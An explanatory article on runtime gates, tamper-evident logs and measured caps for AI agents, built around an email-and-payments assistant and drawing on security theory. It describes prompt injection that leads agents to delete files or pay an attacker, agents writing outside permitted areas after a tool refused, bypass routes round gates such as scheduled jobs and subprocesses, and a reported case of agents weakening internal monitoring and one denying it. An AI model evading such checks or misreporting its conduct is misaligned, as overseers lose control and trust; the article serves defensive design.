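# Gates, audit trails and limits on unsafe tool calls as safety requirements for AI agents

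## What the four requirements are and why agents need them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. The tools are ordinary software for things like searching a mailbox, editing files or moving money. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent has usually acted on its mistake, such as by sending an email, before anyone notices. Anyone who gives an agent real authority therefore wants to control which of its actions go through and to find out afterwards what it did.

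Four requirements cover most of that job: a gate that every action must pass through, a log in which tampering and omissions can be detected, measured caps on unsafe calls and on attempts to bypass the gate, and a limit on how much legitimate work the controls may block. The underlying ideas are much older than language models, and many date from the early 1970s, when engineers wanted people to share one computer without having to trust the programs those people ran.

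### From a request to a transfer

Suppose an assistant handles email and payments for a small firm. It can search the firm's mailbox, read attachments, send messages and order bank transfers. It works under three rules. It may not send personal data to anyone outside a list of approved recipients. It may not transfer more than €1,000 a day to any one recipient. Once the firm revokes its access, it may not send any messages or transfer any money.

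The office manager types a request to pay the printer's March invoice for €640. The next steps follow the loop described in *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models. The harness is the software around the model that carries out its tool calls and returns the results. It sends the model the manager's message, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run an operation with given arguments. Here the call is a request to search the mailbox for the invoice. So far the model has only produced text, and the harness has not yet run the search.

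The harness reads the request, runs the search and adds the email it found to the conversation. On the next pass, the model produces another tool call with the printer's account number, the amount and a payment reference. The harness passes those arguments to the bank's interface, and the bank sends the payment. The confirmation goes back to the model, which writes a sentence to the manager. That output contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

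According to Anthropic, "The model never runs anything on its own." This is useful to anyone who wants control, because other software can intervene after the model makes a request and before the bank receives it. In the basic loop, nothing intervenes, and the harness runs whatever request arrives. For some tools, the firm cannot intervene at that point. Anthropic runs web searches and certain code on its own servers, and the firm's software usually learns of them only after they have finished.

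*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. It lists safety and permissions as one of the harness's seven parts and finds that the agents differ widely in this part. The most minimal system has limits on cost and number of steps, while OpenAI's Codex CLI has policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox enforced by the operating system. The harness also determines what the model sees, which tools it may call and when a run may stop (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026), so much of what follows concerns the harness and the software around it more than the model.

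### The four requirements and how each fails alone

Stated with a little more care, the requirements are these:

1. Every route to a protected effect passes through a gate. A protected effect is a change in the world, or a disclosure, that the rules allow only with authorization. A gate is a check outside the model that allows, denies, alters or holds an action before it takes effect. If a protected effect occurs without the gate's decision, or against it, that is a bypass.
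2. A log has an entry for every relevant action (audit completeness), and a reader can detect later changes to those entries (audit integrity).
3. Caps, meaning stated maximum rates, apply to unsafe calls and to bypass attempts, and somebody checks them by measurement. An unsafe call is a tool call that breaks a stated rule, with separate counts for attempted and executed ones. A bypass attempt is an action that seeks a denied effect by another route, or seeks to weaken the gate or the log.
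4. A further maximum applies to false blocks, which are permitted calls that the gate stops.

The €1,000 ceiling is a runtime limit, not a cap in this sense, because the gate enforces it with a counter on every transfer. A cap concerns how often things go wrong over many calls, so no single call can show whether the system meets it.

Industry standards already include parts of this. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to tools, requires tool servers to have access controls and rate limits. It recommends that clients log tool usage and that a human always be able to deny a call. Its list of security duties sets no numerical limit on how often violations may occur or how much permitted work may fail, so a system could satisfy the whole list and still be unsafe or useless.

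Suppose the firm had a flawless gate but no log. The assistant tries three hundred times to mail the staff list to an unknown address, and the gate stops every attempt. The firm does not learn that its agent has gone wrong, or that a stranger is feeding it instructions, and the next attempt may be one that the rules allow. If money then leaves the firm in a way that the rules permitted but nobody wanted, the firm has no record from which to reconstruct what happened. It also could not show an auditor that the gate was running.

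A flawless log with no gate is worse, because it records the harm without preventing it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of a break-in could replace prevention. Their example in favour was a tactical plan, which a commander can replace after learning that the enemy has seen it. But a record can't reverse a transfer to a thief's account or recall a mailed staff list. Saltzer and Schroeder also doubted that the record would be reliable, because a clever attacker can undo the traces, and they observed that computer systems rarely relied on this approach.

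Caps on unsafe tool calls do not block any calls themselves. If the assistant makes 50,000 tool calls a month, a rate of one unsafe call in 10,000 still means about five a month, and a low average does not prevent the one that does serious harm. But a gate needs the caps as well. People wrote its rules and code, so it will have misses (unsafe calls that it lets through), and nobody knows how many without measurement. Blocked attempts also need to be counted, because an agent that keeps attempting denied actions is a greater risk than one that does not, even in a month when the gate catches every unsafe call.

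The easiest way to get a good violation rate is to deny every call. An assistant that never pays an invoice meets any cap on executed violations. Saltzer and Schroeder listed denial of use as a kind of security violation, alongside unauthorized release and modification of information. They had in mind an intruder who locks people out, but the result is much the same for an office manager whose printing company has stopped delivering over an unpaid invoice. This is the reason for the fourth requirement and for the interest in measuring safe completion, which means finishing a task successfully without breaking any stated rule. An assistant scores badly on this measure if it often breaks rules or if it blocks too many legitimate actions to finish its tasks.

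### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the classic account of what a gate must be. It reported an expert panel's conclusions to the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one machine. Earlier security had mostly meant keeping outsiders away from the computer. The panel worried about users with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs and might use them to take over the system. An agent with a mailbox and a bank connection is in a similar position because it has legitimate access and it is hard to predict what it will try to do with that access.

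The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a concept in which the system checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what the user or program may do. The list can be a table with subjects (those that act) in the rows, objects (what they act on) in the columns, and permitted operations in the cells. For the assistant, a cell might allow it to read the mailbox and send to approved addresses. Anderson then set three conditions for the checking mechanism and gave a reason for each.

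The check must be tamperproof, since it protects nothing if the program being checked can alter it. It must always be invoked. If designers suspend it for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same conditions. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the other two conditions hold in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system. The panel had little faith in break-in exercises as a substitute, because a successful break-in reveals a flaw but, in the report's view, a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown.

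Anderson showed that a machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, failed all three. Its hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But for input and output the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor was too large to serve as the monitor itself, since with its supporting software it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Several teams had also already broken into the system, so it was not protected against tampering.

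The same fault turns up in current agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents and found that individual tools checked file access but nothing checked the process as a whole. In all five runs with Google's Gemini CLI, the model wrote a file outside its permitted area by using a tool other than the file tool. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had refused. The file tool's check was outside the model, as a gate should be, but it covered only one of several ways to write a file. *Kairos* (2026) points out more generally that a defence which watches only the agent's declared tools achieves complete mediation only if the deployment gives the agent no other way to act.

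Complete mediation is Saltzer and Schroeder's name for the rule that the system must check every access to every object for authority. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Designers like to save time by storing the result of an earlier check, but Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that stored results must be updated whenever authority changes. This bears directly on the assistant's third rule. Suppose the gate confirms at nine o'clock that the assistant has access and stores the answer. If the firm revokes access at half past nine and the stored answer isn't updated, a message queued for ten will still go out. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that cutting off access in the middle of a task can severely disrupt the user, a risk the assistant's rule allows.

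Their principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should allow only what the rules explicitly permit and refuse everything else. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. If the firm leaves its accountant off a list of approved recipients, mail to the accountant fails and somebody complains within the day, whereas mail to a fraudster missing from a list of forbidden recipients goes through without complaint. A related property is failing closed, which means that a gate denies the action when the gate itself, or something it depends on, breaks. Li and colleagues tested this on the model-based reviewers built into two of the coding agents, feeding each one five kinds of failed reply, such as empty answers and dropped connections. Both reviewers blocked the action in all five cases, after one to three minutes of retries.

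The reference monitor depends on three stated assumptions: the system correctly identifies who is making each request, the lines of communication are secure and the hardware works. The assistant's gate must likewise establish on whose behalf a transfer is requested, using something more reliable than the agent's word.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a gate

The firm could simply write its three rules into the system prompt, roughly as many operators do. Li and colleagues argue that this meets none of Anderson's conditions. The model may not follow a rule, so the rule is not always in force. Nobody can verify the rule, because its effect depends on the inner workings of a neural network. The rule is also open to tampering, because it sits in the same input as the material it should control.

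That last failure is easiest to see in the payment request. After the mailbox search, the model's input contains the firm's rules, the manager's request and an email from a stranger in one run of text. If the email contains sentences phrased as instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, the model has to work out which text has authority from the text alone. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, argues that when stored content contains a claim of authority, a model cannot establish from that content whether the claim is genuine. With a prompt-level rule, the model that reads the untrusted text must therefore also check its own interpretation of that text.

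Prompt rules help prevent unsafe tool calls but do not eliminate them. Leong gave models file-deletion tasks with forged instructions. Under a system prompt that did not forbid deletion, one fixed wording of the attack led vulnerable models to issue the deletion call in 40 to 100% of trials. Under a prompt that granted read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion, with fifty new wordings of the attack, fifteen models issued the call in 1.76% of 7,500 trials. Because the wordings changed along with the prompt, the rule may not explain the whole difference. The lower rate still amounts to about 130 prohibited deletion calls. It also covers only the wordings the researcher tried, and a real attacker could choose others. *Kairos* similarly describes defences in the prompt or the model as making an agent less likely to follow injected instructions, without any structural guarantee that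 it won't.

Agents can fail to police themselves even when there is no attacker. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal monitoring, and that one of them later wrongly denied doing so (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation, and it had also seen several agents launch software without monitoring (CNA, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*). An agent's account of its own conduct is therefore weak evidence, which is one reason to keep the log where the agent cannot write to it. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that two could rewrite their own transcripts.

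Checks that run outside the model let an operator promise limits that don't depend on the model's behavior. Leong built an external monitor that accepted only signed records and confined deletions to a permitted area. In 1,350 sandbox trials, it rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before a model saw them. Models attempted 83 deletions outside the permitted area, but no files there were lost. Leong presents this as a test that deterministic checks work as designed, which is a narrower claim than resistance to a determined attacker. The monitor could not prevent the misuse of valid permission. When the bad instruction came from a party with genuine authorization, models deleted files inside the permitted area in 31 of 42 trials.

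The firm's assistant has the same weakness. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a payment agent that reads injected text and pays an attacker, then the bill. If that happened with the printer's invoice, the assistant would send €640 to each of two recipients. Each payment would stay under the daily ceiling, no personal data would leave the firm, and the assistant's access would still be valid. A gate that enforced all three rules perfectly would allow both payments, because a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy, as *Agenra* (2026) notes of its own design.

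## Writing rules that a gate can enforce

Somebody has to write the rule that would stop the assistant's €640 payment to an attacker. A gate can enforce that rule only if it is written in a suitable form, and some reasonable sentences in a company policy can't be written in a form that a gate can enforce.

### From a policy to rules

It helps to start from effects and work back to tools. The firm cares about money leaving its account and personal data reaching outsiders, so it lists every tool call that could cause either. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some hard to find, and that a rule against sending holds only if its author has found them all. A bank transfer is one such way, because its reference line carries free text to the owner of the receiving account. A check on the email tool alone would therefore miss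 personal data sent in a transfer. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a study of a system that turns written policies into gates, reports an attack of this kind on a test banking agent. The attack put the user's payment data in the memo of a $0 transfer, which a spending limit would not block.

The list soon grows too long to treat every effect with equal care, so the firm ranks them by whether it can undo them and how far they reach. A second message can correct a confusing one to a colleague. An honest recipient may return a transfer. If a staff list goes to a stranger, the firm cannot get it back, and the stranger can copy it to anyone. Changes to the rules belong near the top even when they are easy to reverse. Adding an address to the approved list takes a second to undo, but until someone does, every message to that address passes the gate.

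Each rule also depends on facts, and the rule's author should write down where each one comes from.

| Rule | Fact the gate needs | Suitable source |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data goes only to approved recipients | Recipient | The tool call itself |
| | Approved list | A file that the agent cannot edit |
| | Whether the content includes personal data | A classifier or a person, both fallible |
| At most €1,000 a day to any one recipient | Account and amount | The tool call itself |
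| | Amount already sent today | The gate's own counter |
| | Today's date | A clock that the agent cannot set |
| Nothing goes out after revocation | Whether access still stands | The firm's access system, at every call |

The last column does not include the agent's own statements. Yu and colleagues' gate likewise takes facts only from the fields of real tool results and from what the user typed, so an injected claim that "the user has approved this transfer" does not affect its decision.

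Their banking policy could also supply the firm's missing rule, since it permits payments only to recipients whom the account holder has identified or who already appear in the transaction history. That would stop the €640 from going to a new attacker account. It would also block payment of the printer's first invoice if the account number appeared only there, and the test gate did refuse a legitimate bill for this reason. To avoid this, the firm could have the manager confirm each new account once. The firm would also need to protect the transaction history, since an attacker who gets an entry into it becomes a trusted payee.

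Yu and colleagues use two types of rule. A prohibition blocks a call while some condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until some condition holds. The prohibition "block if access has been revoked" and the precondition "allow only if access is in force" give different results when the access system fails to answer. The prohibition lets the message out and the precondition stops it, so rules about authority should be preconditions.

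Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults would also deny any call that no rule mentions. The *NOMOS* gate instead blocks only what some rule covers, so a clause that was never turned into a rule silently goes unenforced.

### Safety properties

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a policy. His central result is that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, and Basin (2012) later built on this result to refine Schneider's model. A rule is a safety property if every violation shows in a finite prefix of events and nothing that happens later can repair it. The daily ceiling is a safety property because once €1,001 has gone to one recipient in one day, no later event can undo the violation.

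The restriction exists because a monitor has information only about past steps and the next proposed one. It cannot let a bad sequence continue on the chance that later events will put it right, because the program might stop first. If it rejects a sequence, it must also do so after finitely many steps.

Schneider described these rules with small state machines that he called security automata. His first example forbids sending any message after reading a file. The machine starts in a state that allows both actions, and a file read moves it to another state that has no transition for sending. The assistant's revocation rule has the same structure, with the firm's revocation in place of the file read. The gate runs the machine alongside the agent and refuses any action for which the current state has no transition. Several machines can run at once, each enforcing its own rule, so the firm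 can write and test each rule separately.

Some policies fall outside this class. Suppose the firm wants outsiders to learn nothing about salaries from the assistant's emails. Whether an email reveals anything depends on what the assistant would have written had the salaries been different, which can't be determined from one sequence of events. A monitor can enforce only a stricter substitute, such as a ban on sending anything to outsiders after the assistant opens the payroll file. This also blocks harmless messages. Schneider pointed out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the looser one too, and that the strictest rule permits nothing.

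Other policies are safety properties, but a monitor still can't enforce them. One of Schneider's examples is a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. The monitor can detect a violation after finitely many events, but it can't prevent one because it can't stop time. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead, the monitor can halt the program before it reaches the limit. Later theory separates the actions a monitor can suppress or insert from those it can only observe. Khoury and Hallé (2015) credit this distinction to Basin and colleagues and, in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, extend it to several levels of control. The assistant's gate can only observe events such as midnight, a revocation or a reply from the bank. A workable rule uses these events as conditions for refusing an action the gate can stop, such as a transfer.

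### What a gate in front of irreversible actions can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to tool-using agents, with an email and payments assistant much like the firm's as the example. Ray's gate decides based on the proposed action and the history of actions that went through, and it cannot hold an action for later. Ray requires the gate to be both sound, meaning that no stream of proposals leads to a violation, and transparent, meaning that it never blocks or alters anything in a stream that complies with the policy.

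A gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognize the policy's good prefixes, which are the finite histories that have not yet broken the rule. Ray proves this theorem first for gates with a finite set of states, some storage for data and a set of counters. A version for gates that can run any program requires only that some procedure can decide whether a history is good. In both cases, the policy must permit at least one course of events.

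One direction of the proof also shows how to build the gate. The gate adds the proposed action to the history, checks whether the result is still a good prefix, and refuses the action if it isn't.

Conversely, a gate cannot enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Some endless sequence of actions violates such a policy even though, after any finite number of steps, it could still have continued in a way that complied. If the gate receives this sequence one action at a time, the history at each step is also the start of a compliant sequence. A transparent gate therefore has to allow every action, and the whole violating sequence goes through. Ray shows that neither random decisions nor substituting one action for another gets around this.

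A gate that must allow or block each payment before it is made cannot enforce the policy "every payment is eventually confirmed". A payment that is never confirmed breaks the policy, but not on any particular day, because the confirmation could still arrive later. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have paid and confirmed as the policy requires.

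A monitor that can hold actions back can enforce more rules than one that can only stop the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses monitors that can also suppress and insert actions. Such a monitor holds the payment until the confirmation arrives, which formally enforces the rule. Whether this works for the firm depends on what "confirmed" means. If the manager confirms, holding the payment is fine, but the firm could simply write "no payment without prior approval", which is a safety property anyway. If the printer confirms receipt, the payment is never released, because the printer can't confirm receiving money that hasn't been sent.

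Agents choose each call based on the results of earlier ones, but early models of enforcement ignored results. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) presents a model in which every action must return a result. Monitors in that model can still enforce all safety properties and some other policies, including some that require something good to happen eventually. A gate can therefore still usefully hold actions back, but only those that can wait.

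A similar safety property often provides most of the same protection. The firm could forbid a new payment to any recipient whose previous payment is still unconfirmed. A second payment would break this rule at a definite moment, so a gate that receives confirmations from the bank can prevent it. This limits the firm's exposure to one unconfirmed payment per recipient, though that payment may stay unconfirmed forever.

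### The daily ceiling as a counter

In Ray's version, the gate enforces the €1,000 ceiling with just one counter for each recipient on each day, starting at zero. When the agent proposes a transfer, the gate calculates what the counter would be with the new amount added. If that total is within the ceiling, the gate allows the transfer and updates the counter. Otherwise it refuses the transfer and leaves the counter unchanged.

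| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Sum to test | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, printer, €640 | €0 | €640 | Allow | €640 |
| Monday, printer, €400 | €640 | €1,040 | Deny | €640 |
| Monday, landlord, €900 | €0 | €900 | Allow | €900 |
| Monday, printer, €360 | €640 | €1,000 | Allow | €1,000 |
| Tuesday, printer, €400 | €0 | €400 | Allow | €400 |

On Tuesday there is a new pair with a new counter, so no counter needs resetting. The date must come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied its own date could start a new allowance at any time. Amounts must not be negative, because a transfer of minus €500 would lower the counter.

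The numbers also reveal gaps in the rule. Twenty recipients could receive €1,000 each, so €20,000 could leave in a day without a violation. Another counter for the firm's total would fix that. The assistant could also send the printer €1,000 just before midnight and another €1,000 just after. If the gate identifies recipients by account number, a supplier with two bank accounts has two allowances. And if two transfers of €300 arrive together while the counter stands at €640, the gate might test both against the old value and let the total reach €1,240, so it has to test and update the counter in one step.

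### Rules that depend on meaning

The firm's ban on sending personal data to outsiders is harder to enforce than the ceiling. The gate can look up whether an address is on the approved list, but whether a message contains personal data depends on its meaning, and as Ray notes, only a fallible judge can decide that. The judge might be a language model that scores each message, with the gate blocking any message whose score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer messages with personal data through but blocks more harmless ones.

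Ray's theorem holds here only in a weak sense, because it assumes the answers to such questions are given. When a judge supplies them, the gate perfectly enforces "send outsiders nothing that the judge has flagged", which differs from the firm's rule by the judge's error rate. Ray offers a statistical method for choosing the threshold, which is relevant to whether a system can meet a cap.

Whoever writes the rule can reduce how much the judge has to decide. If the gate checks the address first, mail to approved recipients never reaches the judge. For mail to other addresses, the firm might ban attachments, which a program can check exactly, and leave only the text of the message to the judge. It could instead ban all mail to unapproved addresses and do without a judge, but then the assistant couldn't answer a new customer.

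### Checking rules before they run

As rules accumulate, somebody will eventually want a tool that finds mistakes in them. The most basic check is whether a rule can ever fire, since a rule that no sequence of actions can violate is probably an error. Ray proves that no program can decide this for every rule in a sufficiently rich rule language.

If rules can raise and lower just two counters and test them for zero, no checker can always determine whether a rule can fire. A finite list of instructions using two such counters can carry out any computation that a computer can. Ray translates an arbitrary program of this type into a rule that fires exactly when the program halts. A checker that worked for every rule could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which has been known since the 1930s to be impossible.

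A gate can still enforce such rules, because it only has to work out the next step, which is easy. A checker may also succeed on the particular rules a firm has written, but nobody can build one that works for every rule set in the language.

A checker can handle simple spending ceilings because their counters only go up and the gate compares each one only with a fixed number. Once a counter has passed €1,000, it doesn't matter whether it is at €1,001 or €5,000, so the checker can treat all those values as one. In whole euros, that leaves 1,002 cases, one for each value from 0 to 1,000 and one for everything above. The number of recipients doesn't matter either, because their counters all behave the same way and don't affect each other. If the rule can fire for any recipient, it can fire for a single made-up one. Ray shows that the memory needed for the check grows only polynomially with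 the length of the rules, although the running time can still be long in the worst case. The same fragment covers revocation, a requirement to authenticate before access, and a fixed set of firm-wide quotas.

Rules can easily fall outside this fragment by accident. A ceiling on payments net of refunds needs a counter that goes down. A rule that payments to one supplier never exceed payments to another compares two counters, and Ray notes that such comparisons can bring back the full difficulty even when every counter only rises. A firm that wants rules it can check automatically might record refunds separately and apply the ceiling to gross payments.

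### Compiling a written policy

Most organizations have policies in prose, and translating them into rules by hand is slow. *NOMOS* automates the translation in four passes. The compiler splits the document into clauses, has a language model propose rules for each clause, checks the proposed rules mechanically, and writes out those that pass, each with the sentence it came from. Only the second pass uses a model, and the gate itself runs without one. Yu and colleagues measured about three microseconds per gate decision.

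The model can only propose rules that block certain tools when a condition from a fixed list holds. People prepare this list in advance, and it contains 34 conditions that the gate can evaluate across three customer-service domains. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules more freely and sometimes got them backwards, blocking the permitted case. The compiler runs the proposal pass five times and keeps the rules that appear in a majority of runs.

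Even so, many proposed rules could not have worked. A retail policy told the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. The model also applied an airline policy's customer confirmation requirement to eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed the customer's approval to check a flight's status. Other proposed rules tested an argument that the tool doesn't accept, or required authentication in a domain that has no tool for it.

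The static check catches these defects by comparing each rule with the published list of tools and their arguments and with two small tables describing the conditions. It repaired or rejected 29 of 79 airline proposals and 7 of 53 retail ones. In a separate test with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A frontier model proposing rules for the same airline policy made two of the same kinds of error, so a stronger model reduces but does not remove the need for checking.

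A rule that passes the check names real tools, reads arguments they accept and does not block the only way to satisfy its own condition. The check doesn't cover the gate's own code, which needs separate proofs. It also examines rules mostly one at a time, so two rules constructed by Yu and colleagues passed even though each blocks the tool the other depends on. Above all, the check never compares a rule with the policy text, so it can't establish whether a working rule keeps the meaning of the original sentence.

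A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler instead produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should send them. The rule passed every static check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate and counting how often each rule would have refused calls in successful runs. This one would have refused 47 of 49. The same condition, applied to a tool for restoring phone lines, would have refused none of 44. The condition was therefore wrong only for payment requests, and deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful restriction on restoring lines.

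Compiled rules can also be too permissive. A travel policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had asked for one with the same title and participants, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. An injected event went through because the user had asked the agent to send an email. The rule's test looked for certain verbs in the user's messages, and in another case it refused a genuine request because "add" was not one of them.

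Replay misses subtler mistakes. The airline's policy forbids modifying basic economy flights but allows those passengers to change cabin. One tool handles both, and the compiled rule blocked that tool for every basic economy booking. In replayed conversations that had ended successfully, the rule refused 15 calls that tried to change only the cabin. At least four of those refusals were clearly wrong. The other eleven calls may have broken the policy in ways the rule did not test. No airline rule reached the 90% refusal rate at which the replay raises an alarm.

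Comparing the compiled rules with independently written ones did not reveal the mistake either. Yu and colleagues' 16 hand-written airline rules agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled rules made on the recorded conversations. The person who wrote them had interpreted the basic economy clause the same way as the compiler. The researchers found the mistake only after having a second language model review the refusals against the full policy and checking those it flagged as wrong against the booking records.

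## Placing the gate where every action must pass

Even a correct rule cannot stop an action that does not pass through the gate. Suppose the assistant also has a shell, a tool that runs any command on its machine. It could then write a short script that contacts the bank directly, bypassing a gate in front of the transfer tool.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and worked out which ones a gate can check from each place people install it. They tested four routes and derived the results for the rest from the designs. The gate positions below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

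| Position | What it can inspect | What it misses | What the agent could reach | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check in the agent's own process | Arguments of the calls it wraps | Anything outside the wrapped code | The check itself, if the agent can run code there | The agent may carry on without it |
| Hook in the harness | Tool name, arguments, session | What a program does once it has started | The hook's script or settings | Depends on the harness and its settings |
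| Proxy before the tools | Full content of calls sent through it | Built-in tools and direct connections | Any credentials left on its own machine | Proxied calls stop, other routes stay open |
| Off-host gateway that holds the credentials | Call content and the verified user | Actions that need no credential | Data it has already read | Payments and mail stop |
| Monitor at the system's boundary | Files and network requests that cross it | Tool names and the purpose of an action | Nothing outside, unless it escapes isolation | Nothing leaves |

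This order matters most for an agent that can run its own code. An assistant with four fixed tools and no shell has far fewer ways to bypass a harness hook, so removing a general-purpose tool can help as much as moving the gate.

### Checks in the process and in the harness

The simplest gate is a function that runs just before the tool's code. It receives the exact arguments and adds almost no overhead, but it shares memory and files with the program it restricts. If one of the agent's tools can run code in that process or edit the program's files, an injected instruction can lead the agent to disable the check. For this reason, Kodathala (2026) argues in *aiAuthZ* that a permission system inside a compromised process is also compromised.

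With a hook, the harness pauses before a tool call so that a separate script or plug-in can check it. The hook can inspect the tool's name, its arguments and the session, which is enough to enforce the firm's spending and revocation rules. It has no information about what happens after the tool starts. *ActPlane* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing agent policies in the operating system, notes that a subprocess or compiled program can therefore get around any check on tool calls. If the hook approves a command to tidy the invoices folder, but the script it runs also emails the folder to a stranger, the email never appears as a tool call.

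Delayed work creates a similar gap. If the assistant queues an email in the machine's scheduler, the scheduler sends it later without a new tool call for the hook to check, even if the firm has since revoked access.

In Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, five routes bypass any gate placed above the kernel, the core of the operating system: scheduled jobs, background processes that outlive the call that started them, file and network operations that the harness process performs directly, requests relayed by another program on the same machine, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. Combining a hook with a proxy gives the firm more information about calls it already checks but closes none of these routes.

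Some hooks can't block calls. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) connected the same gate to three harnesses. It could veto a call in DeepSeek Harness, but the OpenCode hook they evaluated could only record a finding. Anyone buying a gate that "supports" a particular harness should ask whether it can block calls there or only record them.

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examines agents built for security testing. Every system it evaluated enforced policy in the orchestrator, the component that directs the agent's work, mostly by checking tool arguments. It recommends enforcing policy in the operating system and sending all network traffic through a proxy outside the agent's environment.

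### A proxy before the tools

A proxy receives tool calls over the network and passes on the ones it allows. It receives the whole request, including the amount, recipient and reference line of a transfer, and it can run where the agent cannot edit it. But the basic version covers only calls to tool servers over HTTP, which are one of the 15 routes. Routing locally run tool servers through the proxy covers two more routes, and blocking all other outbound traffic stops direct network connections.

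*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that works much like a proxy but intercepts calls inside the agent's process. A line of code patches the libraries the agent uses to communicate with its model. When the model returns a tool call, the patched library sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway and waits. The gateway extracts the text from the arguments, checks it against 22 patterns for threats such as malicious database commands, and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The gateway cannot check calls that bypass the patched libraries.

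Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that Yuan and colleagues assembled. It also wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%) and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which matches one of its attack patterns, so an agent that writes many such queries would have a higher rate of false blocks.

The attack result is weak evidence about new attacks. Yuan and colleagues took the 48 cases from documented techniques and earlier benchmarks, and six of the suite's seven categories also appear in the gateway's list of patterns. The test therefore shows that the patterns recognize known attacks of the kinds they cover. Even if the 48 cases were a random sample of all attacks, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence. Real attacks aren't a random sample, because attackers can keep changing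 an attack until it works. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss unseen variants. A transfer of €640 to a thief can look ordinary and contain no text that such patterns would match, so stopping it would depend on the operator's policies.

### One call through OBPE

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a boundary design called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). Besides allowing or denying a request, the boundary can narrow it before it reaches a data source and trim the response before the model reads it. Trimming helps because a secret that has entered the model's input can turn up in a later message. The credential for the data source stays behind the boundary.

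Suppose the firm puts such a boundary in front of its accounting system, and the assistant asks for 1,000 supplier invoices.

First, the platform that runs the agent attaches the agent's identity to the call, outside the arguments that the model writes, so the agent can't claim to be one with a looser policy. A component called a connector then translates the call into terms that rules can use, such as the action "list", the resource "invoice" and the fields an invoice contains. If the connector leaves out a field or an operation, no rule can govern it.

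Next, the boundary applies two policies. The owner's policy comes from whoever is responsible for the accounting data and limits what any agent may do. Every call is denied by default, and only the owner's policy can make it eligible. The agent's policy, which applies only to this assistant, can then leave the decision unchanged or tighten it to a hold or a denial.

| | Owner's policy | Assistant's policy | Combined result |
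|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Permit | No further restriction | Permit |
| Records | All invoices | The office manager's suppliers | The office manager's suppliers |
| Maximum number | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Fields | Supplier, amount, account, notes | Supplier, amount, account, tax number | Supplier, amount, account |

The boundary rewrites the request to ask for at most 100 invoices from the office manager's suppliers and sends it with the stored credential. When the response arrives, the boundary removes any records that either policy excludes and enforces the maximum again in case the accounting system did not apply it. It then drops the other fields, masks text that looks like a password or key, and cleans up surrounding material such as error messages before passing the result to the assistant.

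The assistant's policy listed the tax number, but the result doesn't include it because the owner's policy never allowed it. This holds in general because the two policies combine only through operations that cannot enlarge the owner's grant. If the owner's policy gives a record condition *q*, a maximum *n* and a set of fields *F*, and the agent's policy gives *t*, *m* and *G*, the combined plan uses:

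- the condition *q* AND *t*
- the maximum min(*n*, *m*)
- the fields in both *F* and *G*

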